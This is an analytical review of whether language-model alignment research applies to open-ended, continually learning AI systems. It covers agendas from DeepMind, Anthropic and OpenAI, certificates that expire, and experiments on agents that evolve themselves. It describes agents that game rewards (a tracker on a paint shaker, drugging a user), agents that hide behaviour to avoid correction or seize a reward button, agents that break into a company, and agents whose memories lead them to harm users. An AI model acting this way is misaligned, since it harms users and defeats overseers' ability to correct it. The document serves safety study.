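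None of the headings in the post concerns a system that sets its own tasks or keeps learning after its developers release it. The closest suggestion is probably for safeguards that adapt to attackers' behaviour, though these could adapt without any change to the model. Anthropic also wants better tests of whether models can complete "open-ended tasks" autonomously, but it uses "open-ended" in the everyday sense. The post doesn't claim to be comprehensive, so a missing topic isn't evidence that Anthropic considers it unimportant.

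Some of the research directions would matter a great deal for open-ended learning. Anthropic is interested in what happens when a reward signal has systematic errors and the model is capable enough to exploit them. Zhang and colleagues predicted the same problem for a task generator trained to score highly on a model of what people find interesting. A method that corrected such errors for a chatbot might well help with the task generator too.

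Christiano and DeepMind both cite access to existing systems as a reason to work on language models. Christiano thought working with a concrete model that was already available was one of the best ways to make progress, even for people who expect at least one qualitative change in AI. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind say nobody can develop an effective plan without a basic idea of how AI will be built. But researchers also have access to open-ended systems. Novelty search ran in a simulated maze and OMNI in a two-dimensional game, and a university group could afford to repeat either experiment. These are toy environments, but so were the gridworlds in which Leike and colleagues tested agents in 2017. Researchers lack a self-directed learner that is as capable as a frontier language model and open to outside study.

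Fast feedback is a separate reason from availability, because an available system can still take years to show whether a safety method works. Anthropic says in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it is most optimistic about an "empirically-driven approach". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* likewise lists standardised measurement, experiment and testing among the things safety research needs. Language models suit this approach very well because a researcher can change a prompt or fine-tune a small model and have results the same day.

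Experiments give feedback only on the systems researchers already have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. When OpenAI staff used it internally, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and restored limited access. The company concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment, which means releasing systems gradually and learning from what goes wrong.

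That conclusion is reasonable, since the failures were found through use. But the tests developed on earlier models had missed them. If a system changes while people use it, developers might have to keep repeating this process, and passing a test in March might be weak evidence about the same system in June.

### Assumptions and interests that outsiders infer

Arb Research attributes a much longer list of assumptions to people who work on iterative alignment, including that language models might scale to AGI, that progress will be smooth, that models can't easily deceive people without practice, and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. This list is an outsider's summary of many people's reasoning, and it doesn't fit DeepMind very well. Shah and colleagues do assume fairly smooth progress, but they discuss deceptive models at length and design half of their plan for a model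 that is already misaligned.

The other inferred reason is that companies that sell language models employ many of the people who try to align them. Arb Research lists "most of the industry" as the funder of iterative alignment. None of the agendas gives this as a reason for its choice of topics. DeepMind's comes closest, because Shah and colleagues say they chose the areas most important for a frontier AI company to invest in. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews safety research at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and also analyses the companies' incentives.

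Commercial interest probably explains part of the imbalance, because a safer chatbot is a better product, while a theory of agents that rewrite themselves may never help sell anything. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Christiano argued for studying systems built with known techniques before anyone had a chatbot business to protect. A commercial motive also doesn't make the research misguided, since companies ought to study the models they sell.

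Companies also say they sometimes act against their commercial interests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his second essay on pacing AI development that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that means a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't. This is evidence about how carefully Anthropic builds language models, but it is little evidence of whether the company would fund research on a different kind of system.

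Funders outside the companies also support work on language models, though they could correct the imbalance. For example, Arb Research lists the UK's AI safety institute and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, among the funders of research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. The UK institute also leads The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that combines public and company money, including $7.5 million committed by OpenAI.

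In his own funding call, *AI alignment topics*, however, Christiano expected to support either topics outside the typical research paradigms of machine learning or people with unusual backgrounds. This is consistent with his case for prosaic alignment, because someone can think that most researchers should study the likeliest kind of AI and still spend their own money on what the others neglect.

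### Agendas in 2026

According to Arb Research, OpenAI had no public alignment agenda at the end of 2025, only the personal views of one of its researchers, Boaz Barak. It published much more in 2026, especially after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote for OpenAI that models increasingly work in environments unlike those they trained in, and can fail to carry over the values they learned. He added that the systems around the models are changing quickly. Researchers on open-ended learning would recognise these problems, though Pachocki was writing about models that OpenAI trains towards goals it has chosen.

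Later that month, OpenAI proposed working towards safety cases for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, so developers would have to argue that the training itself is safe. OpenAI calls such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

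The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and deal with alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would check the training data by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks. They would keep records that nobody can alter, and a monitoring system could pause a run automatically. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, senior leaders would also have to approve a run, and staff would write down their objections beforehand. The blogger calls this a good list of aspirations but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

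Containment and monitoring would also be useful for a self-directed learner, because they don't depend on what the system practises. Checking the tasks in advance is harder when the system will invent them later. Developers could inspect the program that generates the tasks, or a sample of its output, but this evidence would be incomplete. A version of this difficulty already exists for ordinary models. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind say that one kind of safety case would argue from how a model was trained, but that it's unclear how to show that training covered enough of the situations the model will meet. This would be even harder to show for a learner that deliberately looks for new situations.

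By November OpenAI had widened the agenda from one part of training to a model's whole development. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) covers research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Each stage still concerns a model that developers train first and release later.

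One of the new rules would restrict some open-ended learners. OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models without live access to the internet, since it can't yet rely on alignment at that stage. A model that updated its weights while exploring the web would break this rule, so it would have to explore inside a sandbox or learn from material OpenAI had collected beforehand.

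## Arguments that open-ended learners need alignment research of their own

The plans that DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published would do much to make open-ended learners safe if those learners raised the same problems as language models. Some researchers think the problems are different. Ecoffet and colleagues argued this in 2020 for open-ended search, Steven Byrnes in 2025 for agents that learn from reward instead of human text, and Sheth and colleagues in 2026 for agents that keep changing after testing. A system could have all of these features or only one, so an argument that is right about some open-ended learners may not apply to others.

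### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which an open-ended search can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the designer wants from the search, which normally includes nobody being harmed. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have their own incentives, which may match neither the ideal objective nor the explicit incentives.

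In directed search, the designer turns the ideal objective almost directly into the explicit incentive. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about what will make the process creative. In novelty search, for example, the guess was that robots rewarded only for novelty would eventually get through a maze.

Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as their case study. Evolution has no designer, so they assign it an ideal objective. They choose beneficial general intelligence because some researchers who imitate evolution hope to build it. The last column below applies the same levels to a chatbot, an example they don't discuss.

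| Level | Biological evolution | A chatbot trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Beneficial general intelligence (by assumption) | A helpful and honest assistant |
| Explicit incentives | Survival and reproduction | A high score from the reward model |
| Agent incentives | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives | Whatever tendencies the model has learned |

Selection for survival and reproduction produced human intelligence, even though neither has an obvious connection with reasoning. It also produced drives that only roughly track survival and reproduction. Hunger helped people's ancestors get enough energy, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Alignment researchers would call this goal misgeneralisation.

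Ecoffet and colleagues consider part of this divergence fortunate because, in their view, nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans departing from the incentive that produced them. People use reason, which presumably evolved because it helped them survive, to question their own desires. They use birth control, and they pursue justice, love and creative work that ruthless competition to reproduce would eliminate.

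Most alignment research aims to prevent agents from escaping their designers' incentives in this way. Researchers worry that a very capable agent could pursue a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, with disastrous results, so its developers need to get the goal right. But the designer of an open-ended search might want agents to outgrow the search's incentives, because those incentives were only a means to something else.

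That conclusion depends heavily on the ideal objective that Ecoffet and colleagues chose for evolution. A designer who had wanted as many human descendants as possible would count birth control as a serious failure. People approve of how human values turned out, but they judge by those same values. Someone running an open-ended search is in the designer's position, and the resulting agents might be just as satisfied with values that this person finds appalling.

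Ecoffet and colleagues ask how likely evolution would be to produce human-like morality a second time. They suggest the odds may be better if there are objective moral truths that a rational agent could discover. Neither the odds nor the existence of such truths is settled. Human morality is evidence that a search can produce good values without aiming at them, but a single case gives little idea of how often this would happen.

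### A safety agenda that starts from the bottom

Because of this tension with conventional alignment, Ecoffet and colleagues call for a separate, bottom-up agenda to study how a search's starting conditions and incentives affect what it produces. They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules without deciding what each firm makes. Their central question is whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. This may be impossible, because small early changes can have large, unforeseeable effects, but there may also be regularities that researchers could learn to exploit.

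Several of the proposed experiments are cheap enough for a university group:

- Run a search for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies end up far apart, a safety test on one of them says little about the others.
- Write down an ideal objective exactly, then train a controller to choose explicit incentives that lead to it. This deliberately leaves out the problem of stating what people want, and asks only whether the search can be steered.
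- Look for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.
- Apply existing interpretability methods to agents from open-ended searches. A search that invents its own network designs may defeat methods that researchers developed for familiar ones.

The evidence from nature is mixed. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control pests did great ecological damage without solving the pest problem.

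In these cases, people succeeded when they selected among animals they already had and failed when they added something to a running ecosystem. Post-training a language model is more like breeding foxes, because developers shape a model that a very broad training process has already produced. The same methods might well work on an agent that an open-ended search has finished producing, but there is much less reason to expect them to work on a search that is still running.

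The proposed agenda also overlaps with language-model alignment more than the argument for it suggests. One idea is to guide open-ended evolution with models of human preferences, the technique that later became standard for chatbots. Another part, on agents that learn in simulation and then fail in the real world, rests on the assumption that open-ended search in the real world is too expensive. That assumption is less safe now that language-model agents act on ordinary computers. Ecoffet and colleagues say they offer few confident recommendations because so little research existed.

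### Safety certificates that expire

Testing a system before release makes sense if the system people use afterwards is similar to the one in the test. Sheth and colleagues argue that this fails for open-ended systems. Let $R(t,s)$ be the harm that an observer who has watched the system up to time $t$ expects from its output at a later time $s$. Let $\epsilon$ be the most harm that anyone is prepared to accept. The output at time $s$ counts as acceptably safe if $R(t,s)\le\epsilon$. The certificate fails for later outputs if there are times $t<s<u$ such that

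$$R(t,s)\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R(t,u)>\epsilon$$

The coin-tossing system that illustrated the definition of open-endedness produces a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Suppose the harm from each output is the square of the number, and the acceptable limit on expected harm is 25. If the observer sees a 0 at step 10, the expected harm is 1 for step 11 and grows by one with every toss, reaching 25 at step 35 and 26 at step 36. At step 10, the observer can therefore certify every output up to step 35 but none after that.

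Checking again helps because an observer who finds a 2 at step 30 can extend the certificate to step 51, since $2^2+21=25$. An observer who finds a 6 should stop the system immediately, because the expected harm of the next output is already 37.

The observer in this example can work out the expiry date in advance. The formula always allows this in principle, because both sides of it use the observer's own estimate at time $t$. It is more worrying if the observer's model of the system is wrong. Suppose the system starts moving by ten at a time instead of one from step 21. The observer at step 10 still calculates a risk of 25 for step 35, but the true expected harm is 1,510. An agent that rewrites its own tools could change in this way, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

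Sheth and colleagues give a second version, which replaces harm with a measure of how far an output departs from human values. They concede that this version doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, since neither condition involves human values. The version about harm doesn't follow from them either. If every number is harmless, the coin-tossing system stays open-ended forever and its certificate never fails. A counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on is perfectly predictable, but it exceeds the limit of 25 when it reaches 6.

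Open-endedness alone doesn't determine whether a system keeps its certificate, but it does make the evaluator's job harder. A frozen language model can also behave badly after passing its tests, because users ask for things the testers never tried, but its weights are the ones the testers examined. With a system that keeps changing, both the inputs and the system differ from those in the test. Sheth and colleagues add that a fixed reward gives some basis for predicting behaviour, because training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. A system without a fixed reward lacks that basis.

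Failures in open-ended learners are also harder to diagnose afterwards. Reproducing a result may require the system's exact internal state and the exact feedback it was getting at the time. Saving regular snapshots would help, though it would take storage space. It still wouldn't fully show which events caused a failure, because changing one early event to test its effect also changes everything that came after it.

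Sheth and colleagues recommend continued testing, along with limits on how different each output can be from the previous ones. The volume of outputs is a serious obstacle to testing. FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs in search of mathematical discoveries, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. A person who checked one iteration a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 2,000 days. Sheth and colleagues suggest that automatic monitors that need little computation should screen everything and flag anything suspicious, which is also how one would monitor a very large number of chatbot conversations.

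### Whether safety, speed and novelty must conflict

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended AI faces an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty. Speed is how fast the system produces outputs, novelty is how original those outputs are, and safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. The strong form of the claim is that improving any two of these necessarily worsens the third. In the caption of their diagram, they make the weaker claim that nobody can maximise all three at once.

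The strong form of the claim is asserted without proof or measurements of the three quantities under different settings. The only example given is a community of agent developers that grew very quickly and accumulated many security flaws. Safety clearly lagged behind speed there, but perhaps the community could have grown just as fast with better checks.

Restricting a search can also improve both safety and useful output. Suppose a drug-discovery system spends a tenth of its time on variants of known nerve agents. A filter that needs little compute could steer it away from them, making it safer and freeing that time for other new molecules. In the maze experiments, the outer walls also limited where the search could go, and they made novelty search more successful, although nobody added them for safety.

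The weaker form is plausible. Once developers have made every safety improvement that has no downside, more safety probably has drawbacks, since checking takes time and some surprising ideas look dangerous until someone investigates them. But this is true of most engineering, including language models. A separate research programme would need to find out how steep the trade-off is in particular settings. Sheth and colleagues make a reasonable start by saying that an art generator can run with weaker guarantees than a system for drug discovery or medical diagnosis.

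Sheth and colleagues also reply to three opposing views. One, held by some researchers, is that groups of agents will develop cooperative behaviour on their own, which would reduce the need for outside control. They answer that coordination in a controlled experiment isn't evidence of reliable safety over long periods, and that group dynamics can make failures worse. This seems right, since agents can also cooperate on something harmful.

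Other researchers value open-ended methods as a safety tool. For example, an open-ended search can generate many different attacks on a model so that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds. Sheth and colleagues agree that this benefit is important and recommend such uses. They reply only that a useful method can still fail in ways that are hard to predict.

The remaining objection is that constraints on open-ended systems may not work, or may remove what makes the systems valuable. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to constrain development broadly, and that early analysis can prevent both harm and heavy-handed regulation later. This addresses the worry about excessive caution but not the concern that constraints may not work. It also fits a little awkwardly with their main position that researchers must address the risks before further development.

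### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Byrnes's argument is about a different kind of system, which two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, Silver and Sutton (2025), describe in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predict that agents will soon learn mostly from interacting with their environment, because high-quality human data is running out and can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

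"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) expects agents that learn mainly from their own experience to keep learning for months or years. Their rewards would come from measurable results in the world, such as exam scores or carbon dioxide levels, instead of from a person's opinion of a proposed action. The paper argues that relying on a human rater limits performance, because the agent can't discover better strategies that the rater undervalues.

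A single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to its user. A neural network would take in what happens between the agent, the user and the environment, and turn it into one number. In a simple version, with measurements $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and adjustable weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the reward is

$$r=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n$$

The system then learns at two levels. The agent learns to maximize its reward under the current weights, while a slower process changes the weights to make the user more satisfied.

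Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the reward starts as steps in thousands plus hours of sleep. A day with 20,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 25, and a day with 8,000 steps and eight hours of sleep scores 16, so the agent pushes the user to walk more. When the user complains of exhaustion, the system halves the weight on steps and triples the weight on sleep. The first day still scores 25, but the second now scores 28, so the agent starts recommending rest.

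Silver and Sutton argue that this could make agents safer in some ways. A reward that turned out to be wrong could be corrected bit by bit, so an agent that made too many paperclips would get a new reward when people became concerned. An agent that keeps learning could also notice when it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. And experiments in the physical world take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself. (That brake would do little to slow an agent that works on software, where results arrive in seconds.)

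In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton acknowledge that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, that agents pursuing long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. They thank Rohin Shah, the first author of DeepMind's safety plan, among others for comments.

The user still sets the goal in this plan, so it isn't open-ended search. But unlike a fixed model, the agent never stops learning and its reward keeps changing.

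### Byrnes's objections

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably work roughly as Silver and Sutton describe, but he thinks their plan for controlling it would fail.

His simplest objection is specification gaming. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. In the example above, a shaker that logged 200,000 steps would earn 100 points even after the user's complaint had halved the weight on steps. If the system then removed steps from the reward, the agent could still drug the user to increase the hours of sleep. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help either, because the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving positive feedback.

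Byrnes imagines a reward built from 100 weighted measurements and calls the set of possible weights "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that a clever method for choosing the weights is useless if every combination leads to dangerous behaviour in a sufficiently capable agent.

Silver and Sutton would presumably reply that the user notices the paint shaker and the system corrects itself. Byrnes accepts that this works today. He describes a cycle in which developers train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. When a game-playing agent collected points by driving a burning boat in circles, its developers could have added rewards for following the course.

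Byrnes expects this cycle of correction to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive and profitable agents. It stops working when an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. If the agent foresees that its developers will change its reward once they discover what it is doing, it has a reason to keep them from finding out. Developers might get some warning from earlier agents that try to hide things and fail, but Byrnes thinks they would just train away the visible deception and carry on.

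An agent that plans well enough and has a goal its developers dislike could try to avoid correction. This is a strong argument against relying on correction alone, but it depends on how capable the agent is and hardly at all on open-endedness, so it applies to a frozen language model too. However, a continual learner's abilities keep growing after release, so its developers may not know when it becomes capable enough to try.

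Byrnes gives a separate reason to expect reward learners to have bad goals in the first place. In his example, someone who sees a man queue and then get ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want some. Most people also have an innate wish to fit in and to be like people they admire. An agent without such drives could learn a great deal about people and what they want without caring about them.

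Pretraining turns what a language model observes directly into what it does. When the training text shows that the next letter is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context, without needing any wish to imitate anyone. Byrnes therefore takes a chatbot's kind behaviour as some real evidence that the model isn't secretly indifferent to people, because it mostly inherits its tendencies from human text. He would take the same behaviour from a pure reward learner as an act, unless someone had invented a reward that made kindness worthwhile for its own sake, which he says nobody has done yet.

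Byrnes (2025) claims in *Foom & Doom 2* that the future AI he expects will be "egregiously misaligned" without some conceptual breakthrough. He grants that the apparently nice behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is some evidence for the view of the researchers he calls optimists. But he finds it bizarre that researchers who focus on language models put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less.

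The contrast between imitation and reward is probably the best reason to doubt that findings about language models will carry over to open-ended learners. The contrast is greatest for an agent that gets all or nearly all of its behaviour from reward, but the agents Silver and Sutton describe don't quite fit that description. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and Silver and Sutton say that future agents may use a language model to choose actions or predict their consequences. Byrnes thought in April 2025 that language models got the overwhelming share of their abilities from pretraining, but he pointed to small but increasing amounts of bad behaviour from reinforcement learning. As pretraining's share falls, more of his argument applies to ordinary language models too.

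### Replies to Byrnes

The longest exchange under Byrnes's post is about whether developers will have to solve specification gaming before they can build very capable reward learners. One commenter argues that they will. Programs such as AlphaZero could become superhuman because board games gave them no way to cheat, but agents doing real work can cheat. If a company set a million AI agents to do AI research and they learned to write convincing papers with false results, the company would make no progress until it fixed the problem. Alignment would then improve along with capability, because no one could profit from the agents otherwise.

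Byrnes replies that a person could withhold the reward until they have checked the work. For example, someone could ask an agent to earn a billion dollars and press a reward button only after checking that the money was in the bank. This would need agents that can learn from rare and delayed rewards, which he thinks developers will have to achieve anyway on the way to AGI. The arrangement, which he compares to controlling an addict's supply of a drug, works until the agent can seize the button.

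The commenter doubts that an agent could do such a difficult job without being able to seize the button, so a year in which it didn't seize it would be good evidence that alignment was going well. Byrnes agrees that this would be encouraging if the agent could seize the button and chose not to, but he worries about an agent that only lacks the opportunity. Another commenter says that what matters most is when fixes for reward hacking stop working. If they stop working before AI can automate AI research, developers will have to invest in alignment. If they last until AI has automated alignment research, that is good too. The danger is that they fail after AI can automate AI research but before it has automated alignment research.

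The two also disagree about whether AI can help with oversight. Byrnes thinks delayed rewards would work for training an agent to make money but not to do alignment research, because the agent would learn to produce arguments that convince people, whether or not they were correct. He notes that experts in the field have disagreed for years, so wrong arguments evidently can convince people. He agrees with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who doubts that people can check such work easily. The commenter replies that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

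The same disagreement matters for plans to have one AI supervise another, including DeepMind's plan to have AI help people judge a model's outputs. If overseers learn from human approval, they may also learn to be convincing instead of right. Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that change along with the system they watch and might be open-ended themselves. This could help them keep up, but they would need renewed certificates too. It would be safer if the overseer changed more slowly than the system, or if people could at least test it on cases where they know the answer.

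A different commenter suggests that reinforcement learning may give an agent habits, attractions and aversions, as it seems to do in humans, without making it explicitly pursue reward. Byrnes answers that the distinction makes little difference, because an agent can be callous out of habit as well as by calculation. He adds that an agent that keeps learning soon becomes familiar with new situations. Goal misgeneralisation would then usually correct itself, except when an action is irreversible or the agent deliberately avoids a situation.

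Continual learning could correct an agent's mistaken goal, whereas a frozen model keeps such a goal until someone retrains it. The other arguments leave out this advantage. One major exception is actions that would take an agent only one attempt, such as copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward, because correction could come too late.

Another commenter asked how Byrnes would cope if the world changed faster than anyone could edit the reward. Byrnes suggested that people might give an AI human-like social instincts and then trust where its reasoning led, much as they entrust the future to their children. The commenter objected that trusting children in this way has been acceptable so far only because each generation could undo the previous one's mistakes, and powerful AI may make that impossible. The same objection applies to Ecoffet and colleagues' hope that agents might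 outgrow their original incentives.

### What the two kinds of system share

One objection is that most of these problems already occur in language models. As the table of incentives shows, a chatbot also has a designer with a purpose, a reward that captures this purpose imperfectly, and learned tendencies that may match neither. Ecoffet and colleagues adapted their levels from earlier work on AI safety in general. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation aren't specific to the agents that Byrnes describes.

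The suggested remedies also overlap. Sheth and colleagues' recommendations include written principles, interpretable reasoning, preference models that adjust to new feedback, and adversarial testing, many of which researchers developed for language models. Sheth and colleagues say existing versions aren't enough because they assume a fairly stable model and task, but adapting them would take much less work than inventing new methods.

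Sheth and colleagues also say they are mainly concerned with open-ended agents built on language models, as most current ones are. Such an agent begins with habits learned from human text, so Byrnes's worst case doesn't apply to it at the start. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether those habits survive long periods of further learning.

Sheth and colleagues point out that agents, tools and environments can each be safe on their own and still produce harmful results together. Suppose one language model writes the tasks, a second practises them, and a third selects which results to keep. Testing each model separately wouldn't reveal whether the tasks slowly drift towards something dangerous, so researchers would have to run the whole loop for a long time.

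### Differences of kind and of degree

One difference in kind is that some open-ended learners have no stated target. When a system is rewarded for correct answers, its developer can check whether it is doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When a search rewards only novelty or survival, the reward doesn't describe a desired result, so the designer can't fix problems by specifying the same goal better. The designer has to change the conditions of the search and see what happens. This argument applies fully to systems such as Tierra and novelty search, but only partly to OMNI, whose tasks are supposed to interest humans.

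Another difference in kind is that an open-ended learner can change after people test it. A model with frozen weights and no lasting memory remains the system that was tested, but once a system changes its own weights, the test results describe an earlier version. Researchers then need to know how its goals change as well as what they are at one moment, and few methods for studying fixed models show this directly. An agent that only adds notes to its memory is an intermediate case, because developers can delete the notes and get the original back.

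Copying human behaviour and learning from reward are different kinds of training, but nearly all the systems developers build combine them, so those systems mostly differ in how much they use each. An agent that kept learning from reward for years could move far from the human behaviour it started with, without any clear point at which it stopped being human-like.

Open-ended systems are harder to predict, take more resources to oversee, fail in ways that are harder to trace, and face a stronger tension between safety and speed. These problems are sometimes much worse than in other AI systems, but they differ only in degree, and alignment researchers already work on them. An agent's ability to plan around correction is also a shared problem, because it depends mainly on how capable the agent is.

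The case for separate research is therefore strongest for systems that change their own weights or rewards over long periods and for searches with no stated target, and weakest for language-model agents that accumulate memories and tools while their weights stay frozen. If developers move gradually from these agents to ones that retrain themselves, researchers could start with existing alignment methods but would need to check at each step whether the methods still worked.

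## Experiments on whether language-model findings carry over to systems that keep changing

Researchers have mostly tested whether findings carry over by measuring how safe an agent is, letting it change itself, measuring again and then trying a repair. These experiments can show whether familiar failures turn up in changing systems and whether familiar repairs work there. So far, the failures have carried over better than the repairs. The most direct test would be to take an alignment method that works on a fixed language model and apply it, unchanged, to a system that keeps learning.

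### A game agent that learned the wrong goal

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation predates the shift to language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generated levels with varying layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for collecting it.

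The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but in training, going right had earned exactly as much as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

Agents missed the coin only slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere.

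An open-ended learner might therefore avoid some of these mistakes, since it keeps generating new tasks that could break a false link between the reward and something else. But variety didn't help in CoinRun, because the levels varied in ways that left the link intact. An open-ended learner varies its tasks according to a measure of novelty or interest, so a false link that the measure doesn't capture could survive any number of new tasks.

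*CoinRun* (2023) let an agent keep learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about reward there. The paper reports that the agent generalised to the right goal. This fits Byrnes's point that an agent that keeps learning can correct a mistaken goal, although this one used an algorithm designed for that purpose. The agents in the original tests had stopped learning, so those tests show how fixed systems behave in new situations.

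### Language-model agents that become less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied language-model agents that do go on changing. They use the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to harm that nobody intended. In their notation, $\theta_i$ is the state of the agent before task $i$. It consists of the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (how it orders its steps and combines the results). After the task, a rule $f$ produces the next state:

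$$\theta_{i+1}=f(\theta_i,\tau_i,r_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the record of what the agent did, and $r_i$ is the feedback it received. Designers choose $f$ to get the best performance over many tasks, so the rule protects safety only if the feedback happens to reflect it.

The first experiments were on changes to the model's weights. In a training method called Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between writing coding problems and solving them. Every model trained this way handled standard sets of harmful requests less safely afterwards, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. When Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually. An agent that had learned to operate a computer from its own failures lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously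 avoided.

It isn't clear how much of this decline in safety comes from the models writing their own tasks, because there was no comparison with a model that did the same amount of training on problems written by people. Qi and colleagues, whom Shao and colleagues cite, had already found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when users don't intend it. If that explains the decline, a problem already found in fixed language models has carried over to self-training ones. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also started as base models, which had little safety training to lose. The computer-use agent is better evidence on this point because it started from a preference-tuned model.

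Changes to memory had a larger effect, although the weights stayed the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through a set of real software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4% without them.

They also gave seven leading models memories of earlier customers or patients and the ratings they had left. In one case, a medical assistant's memory linked reassurance with good ratings. When a user said they had been shot, the assistant offered comfort and suggested deep breathing. In more than 60% of cases, several of the best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had scored well in the past but harmed someone's interests. No model ever did so without the memories.

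This is specification gaming without any training. However, the researchers wrote most of the memories by hand to make the bad shortcut look successful, so the result shows how easily such memories mislead a model but gives little evidence of how often an agent would collect them. One longer simulation gives some evidence on that question. A customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The researchers used only ten test questions, but the pattern matters for planning regular safety tests because a sudden decline, unlike a gradual one, may give no warning.

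In the workflow experiment, a program searched for the best way to organise a model's work on coding problems. After 20 rounds, it had arrived at a workflow that looks harmless, in which the model writes three answers and another step picks or combines the best. That step tended to pick the more detailed answer, so for a harmful request it could choose working malicious code over a harmless imitation.

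The table gives the results for memory and workflow on the same set of requests for harmful code. The refusal and success rates don't add up to 100% because some attempts are neither refused nor successful.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
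| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Both repairs were extra instructions. One told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and the other told the selection step to consider safety. Each recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Shao and colleagues gave the self-trained models a short round of safety training afterwards, which raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. None of these fixes fully restored safety, though they were simple first attempts and better versions might do much more. They are also what a developer who had worked on chatbots would probably try first.

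The findings about tools are weaker evidence of decline. Eight models each wrote a tool for a harmless task and then got a similar task with a security risk. On average, they handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. It's hard to tell how much of this came from reusing tools, because there was no comparison in which the models did the second task from scratch.

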